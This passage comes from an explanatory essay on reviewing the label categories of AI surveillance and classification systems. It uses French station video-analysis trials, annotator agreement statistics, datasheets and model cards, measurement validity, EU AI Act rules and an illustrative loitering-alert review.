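$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

They have covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to complete agreement.

A result this low shows that the label is not yet a fair target for a model. On the 25 disputed clips, any answer the model gives will contradict one of the two people. Its average agreement with them therefore can't exceed 87.5%, so a vendor that promises 95% could reach it only by matching one person's opinion.

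Low agreement doesn't show why people disagree. It can help to have both people label the clips again after learning what really happened, such as whether the owner came back and what was in the bag. If the disputed clips drop from 25 to 5, the disagreement came mostly from missing information, and the label is a proxy for something the camera can't see. If 25 are still disputed, the two people probably interpret the label differently or disagree about what staff should do. Clearer instructions may resolve differences in interpretation. If the disagreement persists, the label probably contains a value judgment that somebody has to make openly.

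Kappa can also be low when two annotators hardly ever disagree. Suppose they label 100 clips. Both say "yes" to one clip and "no" to 96, and of the other three, the first annotator says "yes" to two and the second says "yes" to one. They agree 97% of the time, but kappa is only 0.39. Events that matter for safety are usually rare, so this will happen often. An evaluator should publish kappa along with the number of clips both annotators marked "yes", the number both marked "no", and the number for each of the two kinds of disagreement.

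High agreement is harder to interpret than low agreement, because people can also share a prejudice. If two guards both distrust teenagers in hoods, their kappa for "suspicious" could be 1. Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance, not for agreement that comes from a shared prejudice. Recruiting more guards with the same training and experience wouldn't help either.

It is better to recruit people who are likely to see things differently, including some whom the label might be used against. If guards agree with each other at 0.8 but with teenage passengers at only 0.2, the high figure reflects a view the guards share. The gap doesn't prove the guards wrong, since they may know things about theft that passengers don't. Records of what happened after each alert could help show whether they do.

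### Changing only the list

The second test keeps the model and the images fixed and changes only the labels. When OpenAI's researchers added "child" to CLIP's list of labels, most of the offensive labels it had given young children disappeared. The same method can help with falls.

Suppose an open-vocabulary model sorts 1,000 clips using the labels "person who has fallen" and "nobody on the ground". It raises 40 fall alerts, of which 10 are real. The evaluator then adds the label "person sitting or lying down by choice" and runs the same model again. Of the 40 clips, 24 move to the new label, including 22 of people who were resting and 2 of people who had fallen. That leaves 16 alerts, of which 8 are real falls.

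Precision doubled from 25% to 50% without any change to the model, so much of the trouble came from the list of categories. Resting people had no label of their own, and "fallen" was the closest match. If the 30 false alerts had still been labeled "fallen", the model or the footage would have been the more likely cause.

A large shift still doesn't show that the new list is better. The system now misses two more of the ten real falls, and whether that is worth sparing 22 people an unnecessary visit is a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. An evaluator also has to check which labels the outputs moved to, because an error moved to a label that triggers no alert can disappear from the statistics while the person on the ground still gets no help.

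A closed-set classifier must be retrained before it can use a new category, which changes the model being tested. But an evaluator can still merge or remove labels, or score old outputs against a new definition, as with SNCF's two precision figures for abandoned objects. The company selling the software could quote the higher figure and a critic the lower one, even if they agreed about what every image showed.

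The reverse test keeps the label and changes the model. If every model fails, that is weak evidence against the label unless people also struggle to apply it. In the French trial, software from two companies did badly at detecting fires, mistaking car lights, flashing beacons and illuminated signs for flames. People rarely disagree about whether something is on fire, so the fault lay in the models.

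### Who bears the errors and the consequences

A label can pass both of these tests and still harm a particular group. The third test compares how often the software is wrong about each group and what happens to people in each group after an alert. The mistakes about homeless people in French stations can illustrate this, with invented numbers because the real ones are unknown.

| | Seen by the cameras | Labeled as objects | Made to leave |
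|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers walking or standing | 9,500 | 19 | 0 |
| Travelers sitting still | 400 | 40 | 2 |
| Homeless people sitting still | 100 | 10 | 8 |

The overall error rate is 0.7%, but the software mislabels 10% of homeless people and only 0.6% of travelers. A homeless person is therefore about 17 times as likely as a traveler to be mistaken for an object.

This shows that the burden is unequal but not why. Comparing people in the same posture helps explain it, because here the software is wrong about 10% of people who sit still, whether or not they are homeless. It therefore needs more training pictures of people sitting, rather than of homeless people in particular. If the error rates had also differed among seated people, something besides posture would be affecting them, such as blankets, bags or the corners of the station where homeless people tend to sit.

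The last column shows that staff made 8 of the 10 mislabeled homeless people leave, compared with 2 of the 40 seated travelers. The software's error rate was the same for both groups, so this difference came from how staff responded rather than from the model. A perfect model would prevent these encounters, but it would not stop staff from treating people unequally after a correct alert, and an audit that measured only error rates would miss that unequal treatment.

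Comparing consequences matters most when the alerts are correct. If a station replaced "abandoned object" with "person on the ground" and the software had an error rate of zero for every group, most of the alerts might still be about homeless people. Whether that is a fault depends on whether staff help them or order them to leave.

Like other audits of people, this test is difficult because someone has to record who belongs to which group. Footage can't show whether a person is homeless, and guessing would repeat the mistake the audit is meant to find.

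### A longer trial in more places

The French trial was due to end on March 31, 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through an amendment to a transport security bill, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council found that the amendment had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to a submission to the Council by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). According to the Assemblée nationale, a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then included an article to extend the trial, and this prolonged it until 2027.

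The government sought a further extension in a broad security bill known as RIPOST. Senators debated the article on May 20, 2026, according to the record of the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). The article later dropped out of the bill, and the government restored it with an amendment dated July 2, which the lower house adopted. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026) extends the trial to December 31, 2030. It also adds other kinds of events, such as international summits, and buildings or public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, such as a tourist site. The interior minister lists the places.

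The amendment became law. On August 14, the Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law but struck down several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension survived as article 50, La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reported on September 9, when the list of places was still unknown. The group, which opposes the technology, says authorizations can now last three months and officials can renew them for as long as the threat continues, so the surveillance could become almost permanent. Lawmakers dropped a proposal to legalize software that analyzes shoppers' movements in supermarkets.

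The amendment changes where and when the software can run, while the government still chooses the detectable events by decree. But a label can work differently in a new place. Hundreds of people may be sitting on the steps of a famous monument with bags beside them, and a dense crowd there may be normal. Error rates from metro corridors during the Olympics are weak evidence of how well "abandoned object" or "too many people" would work there.

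The government argues that testing the software more often and in more varied settings will produce better lessons for the final evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's findings partly support this. It found that results improved when staff had more time to adjust the settings, and that the huge police presence at the Olympics made the software's usefulness hard to judge. But four more years of alerts won't show whether the categories are sound unless staff record whether each bad alert was wrong or merely unwanted, and somebody looks for the events that produced no alert. In September, La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

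## Making taxonomy review part of evaluation and alignment work

The committee that evaluated the French trial could show that many alerts were useless, but a decree had fixed the eight labels before the committee started work. A taxonomy review examines and documents which categories a system should have, what they mean and what their consequences are. It is most useful before anyone buys cameras or trains a model, when dropping a label takes almost no work. The steps below are listed in the order they are done.

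| Step | Who should decide | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose | The organization that will act on the output, not the vendor | The purpose is so broad, such as "safety", that any label would serve it |
| 2. Justify each label | The designer makes the case, and someone outside the project has to agree | Reviewers approve the whole list at once, or accept a label because it came with the product |
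| 3. Name the default and the rejection option | Managers who answer for the consequences, once engineers have explained the options | "Unknown" exists, but the system treats it as harmless |
| 4. List the actions each label sets off | Those managers and the staff who will receive the output | The list covers the official procedure but not what staff do in practice |
| 5. Consult the people labeled | Each group chooses who speaks for it | The organization has already signed the contract |
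| 6. Test | Someone who neither sells nor runs the system | The tester examines only the alerts, or reports a single accuracy figure |
| 7. Approve | A named person with the power to refuse | The approver's own project depends on a yes |
| 8. Fix what reopens the question | The approver, who also names an employee to watch for it | The only condition is a date several years away |

The order of these steps matters because a label can only be justified against a purpose, and passengers can't say whether they object to a label until they know what it leads to. Many people would accept an alert if it led to an offer of help but not if it led to a guard being sent. Consultation comes before testing because it can change what the testers look for.

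In the second step, the designer defines each label, says whether it is descriptive, a proxy or evaluative, and explains what would go wrong without it. If nobody can name a loss that matters for the stated purpose, the designer should remove the label. ImageNet's separate categories for assistant and associate professors would have failed this test.

The third and fourth steps need the most detail where a label can do the most harm. Uber's software had an "other" category, but it treated anything in that category as stationary. The consequences of a label can also become harsher while the label stays the same, as with London's fare evasion trigger, so attaching a new action to a label should reopen its review.

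The developers of a photo app that sorts dogs from cats could complete this review in an hour. The full procedure is meant for labels applied to people and labels that can lead to someone being stopped, refused or attacked.

### What datasheets and model cards cover

Two well-known forms of documentation already overlap with these steps. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with written answers to a set of questions, as electronic components come with datasheets. Creators describe the labels, explain how they identified groups such as age or gender, list tasks the data should not be used for, and say who will correct mistakes.

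A conscientious curator could have answered all of these questions about ImageNet's "debtor" category by saying that the label came from WordNet, that workers on Mechanical Turk checked the pictures, and that nobody should use the label to assess loans. But none of the questions is about why a collection of pictures needs the category at all. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, meaning that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, although it may reveal that they don't.

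Model cards do a similar job for trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of intended and unsuitable uses, the reasons for any threshold, and results for different groups of people. The paper's sample card for a smile detector warns against using it to detect emotion, because annotators judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling. That warning could stop a customer from using a descriptive label as a proxy for emotion.

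Their other sample card describes a model that scores online comments for "toxicity". It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether a comment drives people away is a factual question, but calling it unreasonable is a value judgment. The card doesn't specify whose judgment counts, so a reviewer would have to ask.

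Mitchell and colleagues recognize that people want different things from a model. Those who run a surveillance system may care most about not missing anyone, while those under surveillance may care most about false alarms. They recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. But they leave open whether a dataset should label people by race or gender at all. They also intend a model card to come after a careful review has found that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, so the card can't replace that review.

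Neither proposal offers much evidence that documentation changes what developers do. Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the sections on collecting and using data. This suggests that the design of a form affects whether people fill it in, but not that anyone dropped a category as a result. Gebru and colleagues also report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began to pilot datasheets, which shows interest but not that the datasheets changed what developers did.

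The toxicity model's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. But users had noticed the problem themselves, and the model card recorded the improvement afterwards. Hardly any developers adopted ImageNet's cleaned release, which is also discouraging. A form probably has more effect when someone can block a product's release until the answers are satisfactory.

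### Accurate labels that serve the wrong end

Datasheets leave out the question of whether a proxy is good enough. Social scientists have more experience with it, because they often study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and have to justify the proxies they use. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair software come from a mismatch between a proxy and what it is supposed to measure. They ask first whether a measurement is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed, and then examine seven aspects of its validity.

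All seven can help a reviewer judge whether a 15-minute wait in a ticket hall is a good sign that someone needs help.

- Face validity: do the people it flags look as if they might need help?
- Content validity: does it cover every way of needing help and nothing else? It would miss someone who feels faint after two minutes.
- Convergent validity: does it pick out the same people as a method the station already trusts, such as an experienced employee asking around?
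- Discriminant validity: is it really detecting something else, such as having nowhere warm to go?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related events outside the definition, such as calls for an ambulance?
- Hypothesis validity: does it fit what staff already know, for instance that more people need help when trains are canceled?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people because the station uses it?

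Jacobs and Wallach's best example of a mismatch comes from American health care, where models choose patients for programs that give extra support to people with the greatest medical needs. Many of these models instead predict who will cost the most. Black patients with the same needs as white patients had cost less in the past, largely because they had less access to care. In one model that researchers analyzed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

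Better prediction would not have solved this. Of two equally sick patients, one might cost $10,000 next year and the other only $6,000 because she struggles to get appointments. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will reject the second patient even if the model predicts both costs exactly.

Jacobs and Wallach's example shows that a system can match its labels perfectly and still serve the wrong end. An evaluator who scores the system against those labels will find nothing wrong. This is the clearest link between label sets and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend. The link shouldn't be overstated, because Jacobs and Wallach write about fairness and measurement, not alignment.

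Of the seven kinds of validity Jacobs and Wallach describe, only consequential validity could rule out a label with no errors at all. They say nobody should use a measurement in a setting where it would compromise values that people want to uphold. They don't say whose values should take priority, and no measurement theory could settle that. They argue that people should debate values openly, because a debate conducted in mathematics excludes the people the system affects most.

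Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a practical way to involve more people in reviewing a taxonomy, which is to separate the explicit definition of a concept from the classifiers, instructions and scoring rules that measure it. Although few passengers could criticize a neural network, they can read a definition such as "stays in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes" and object to it.

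Wallach and colleagues' main example is a test for text that demeans social groups. The designers might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People with disabilities could then point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which an engineer might have taken for a compliment. Wallach and colleagues warn that people may feel excluded if the designers ask for their views only after deciding what counts as demeaning.

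### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of the second step a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and biometrics. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to address labeling, possible bias and gaps when they manage training and test data. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

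If the loitering trigger counted as high-risk, its developer would have to write down the assumption that a long wait represents a need for help. That would be progress, because TfL published nothing linking raised arms to aggression beyond calling them "common behaviour". But Article 10 doesn't require the developer to show the assumption to passengers or to explain why the category should exist. A loitering alert may also fall outside the high-risk uses, depending on who runs it and why.

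Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The Act's original bans, including those on some biometric categorization and emotion recognition | February 2, 2025 |
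| Duties for high-risk uses such as biometrics, hiring and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The bans go further than Article 10, because they remove categories instead of asking developers to document them. One ban covers software that uses a person's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, so the ban doesn't cover the male-or-female classifiers that Keyes criticized.

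The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education. The law firm CMS, summarizing the Commission's guidelines, gives the example of a call center that tracks its customers' emotions by voice, which the ban does not cover. The call center generally could not track its employees' emotions this way. This distinction makes sense if the danger is an employer's power over staff, but anger is no easier to infer from a customer's voice than from an employee's.

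The EU AI Act seems to treat intentions differently from emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but that its ban mentions only emotions. Software that claims to use an employee's face to infer that they intend to steal might therefore count as high-risk but still be legal.

The European Union's July regulation is also relevant to the audit dilemma. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organizations that use those systems and to other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. This is consistent with keeping disputed categories in test data and out of the product.

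### Lists of hazards are label sets too

An auditor evaluating an AI system's safety also works from categories, usually a list of possible harms, and is unlikely to find a harm that isn't on the list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 such lists. The list it presents, which the auditing company Eticas uses, has 70 active risks in 10 categories.

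Eticas is unusually frank about where its risk taxonomy came from, describing its structure as "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". The most detailed parts cover the problems that its auditors kept finding. The auditors split a risk in two if it needs two test methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. This makes an audit easier to plan, but it groups harms by how to test for them rather than by who suffers from them.

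Other lists categorize risks differently. Eticas has a single entry for systems that produce worse outcomes for protected groups, whether the systems work less well for those groups or give them fewer jobs and loans. Eticas matches this entry to two in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,700 risks. One covers unfair discrimination and the other covers unequal performance across groups.

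The difference can change what an audit appears to show. Say a hiring tool often misunderstands applicants with certain accents and also recommends too few of them for interviews, and both problems get the worst severity score. Eticas grades an entry by its worst result, so if the company fixes the speech recognition but not the recommendations, Eticas's single entry still fails. If the problems had separate entries, the same tool would now pass one of them. The company would probably prefer separate entries, while the rejected applicants would probably prefer a single one.

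Severity thresholds also contain value judgments, which measurement alone could not have produced. Eticas gives its worst score when a model reveals personal data from its training in 30% of attempts, but the threshold is 60% for data that a user typed in. Eticas reasons, sensibly, that users know they typed the data in, whereas people may not know their details were in the training data.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish these thresholds as an example and keep most of the others private, along with 38 of the 70 risks that they consider still in development, so outsiders can't review them. Their way of marking missing tests is worth copying, though. When Eticas has listed a way for a risk to occur but has no test for it yet, the entry shows an empty slot, so nobody can mistake a missing test for a clean result.

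Software can now do some of the reviewing. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that sort large collections of text into categories. A critic agent checks the number of categories, their descriptions, and whether they overlap, leave gaps, differ too much in breadth or have unclear boundaries. Another agent can then recommend merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing a category.

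These checks would save reviewers much tedious work, although the system handles text, such as questions to a bank, and not camera footage. The critic can also flag categories that don't suit the user's stated purpose, but it takes that purpose as given and doesn't check whether a category should exist. If an employer asked for staff messages sorted by loyalty, "loyal" and "disloyal" might pass every test.

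### An illustrative review of one trigger

The record below is invented. It reviews a trigger much like one from the London trial, at an imaginary station.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "Loitering for more than 15 minutes" in the ticket hall |
| Purpose | To find people who are lost, unwell or stranded |
| Definition | One person stays inside the marked area for more than 15 minutes |
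| Kind of claim | Descriptive as defined, but a proxy for needing help. The word "loitering" adds a judgment that the person has no good reason to be there |
| Justification | Late in the evening, staff are often on the platforms and can't see the hall |
| Default | If the software loses sight of someone, it restarts the clock |
| Rejection option | If a crowd blocks the view, the screen shows "cannot tell" |
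| Permitted action | An employee may offer help |
| Forbidden actions | Searching people, calling the police or telling anyone to leave because of an alert |
| Consultation | A disabled passengers' group wanted the alert, because its members sometimes wait for assistance that never comes. A homelessness charity wanted it removed, because its clients shelter in the hall |
| Four-week test | 600 alerts, of which 570 fit the definition. Of those 570 people, 57 needed help, 399 were waiting for someone and 114 were sheltering |
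| Missed events | The software detected 34 of 40 waits that staff acted out |
| Consequences | Staff told 41 of the 114 people sheltering to leave, and 6 of the 399 who were waiting for someone |
| Approver | The operator's head of customer service, who did not commission the software. The charity's objection is attached |
| What reopens the review | A new use, place or permitted action; a software update; any case of staff telling someone to leave because of an alert; or 12 months |
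| Decision | Narrow: run the trigger only in the last 90 minutes of service, and call it "in ticket hall over 15 minutes" |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since 570 of the 600 alerts fit the definition. But only 9.5% of all 600 led to someone who needed help, so keeping the same trigger is justified only if the station puts a very high value on each person found. Changing only the name would remove the insult but leave all 600 alerts.

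Narrowing the trigger helps because most of the useful alerts came late in the day. The last 90 minutes of service produced 120 alerts, and 42 of them (35%) were for someone who needed help. Only 15 of the other 480 were. Under the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, the daytime alerts would be worth having only if missing one person in need was at least 31 times as bad as a needless check (465 divided by 15). The approver decided it wasn't, because staff are in the hall during the day and passengers can ask them for help.

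Someone else might reasonably choose a different ratio, but they could see from the record what they were disagreeing with. The decision also doesn't fully resolve the charity's objection, because 22 of the 120 late alerts concerned people who were sheltering, and a written rule may not stop staff from telling such people to leave. If the approver had found the rule impossible to enforce, removing the trigger would have been the better decision.

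### Objections to taxonomy review

Review takes time. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that checking validity can be slow, and paperwork helped deter the Paris police from one use of their software. Matching the effort to the stakes partly addresses this problem, and Wallach and colleagues recommend stronger evidence when a measurement will inform serious decisions. They add that a team that already thinks about its assumptions shouldn't find it hard to write them down. In an emergency, an approver could allow a label for two weeks, after which it would lapse unless someone had completed the review.

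An organization can also consult people for show, holding a meeting and then changing nothing. Outsiders can detect this if the record lists what each group asked for, what changed and the reason for every refusal. Consultation should also happen early, because a group that first hears of a label after the cameras are installed can usually change only the wording. An organization can still ignore what it hears, so the approver should be someone other than the person who wants the system.

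Affected groups often disagree, as the two groups in the record do. Blind users also disagree about whether image descriptions should mention race. A vote would be a poor way to settle such disputes, because the people harmed most may be a small minority. Sometimes the designer can satisfy both sides, for instance by letting each blind user choose how much a description includes. Otherwise the approver has to decide, give reasons and record the objection so that a later reviewer can reconsider it. Even choosing whom to consult favors some groups over others. Wallach and colleagues make this point about choosing which groups a test for demeaning text should cover.

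The hardest objection to answer is that reform can legitimize a system that shouldn't exist. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people may adopt a system without examining it because someone has called it "fair", and calling it "reviewed" could have the same effect. Giving the "loitering" category a politer name does little to address the concern of someone who thinks stations should never analyze passengers' behavior.

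A review can reduce this risk if reviewers can reject the whole system from the start and if they record which questions they had no authority to answer. For example, a legislature, not a station manager, should decide whether the police may infer people's political opinions from their faces. But organizations seldom review a system they don't already want. Critics who take part may therefore make the system more credible, but if they refuse, the people who want it will choose the labels without them.
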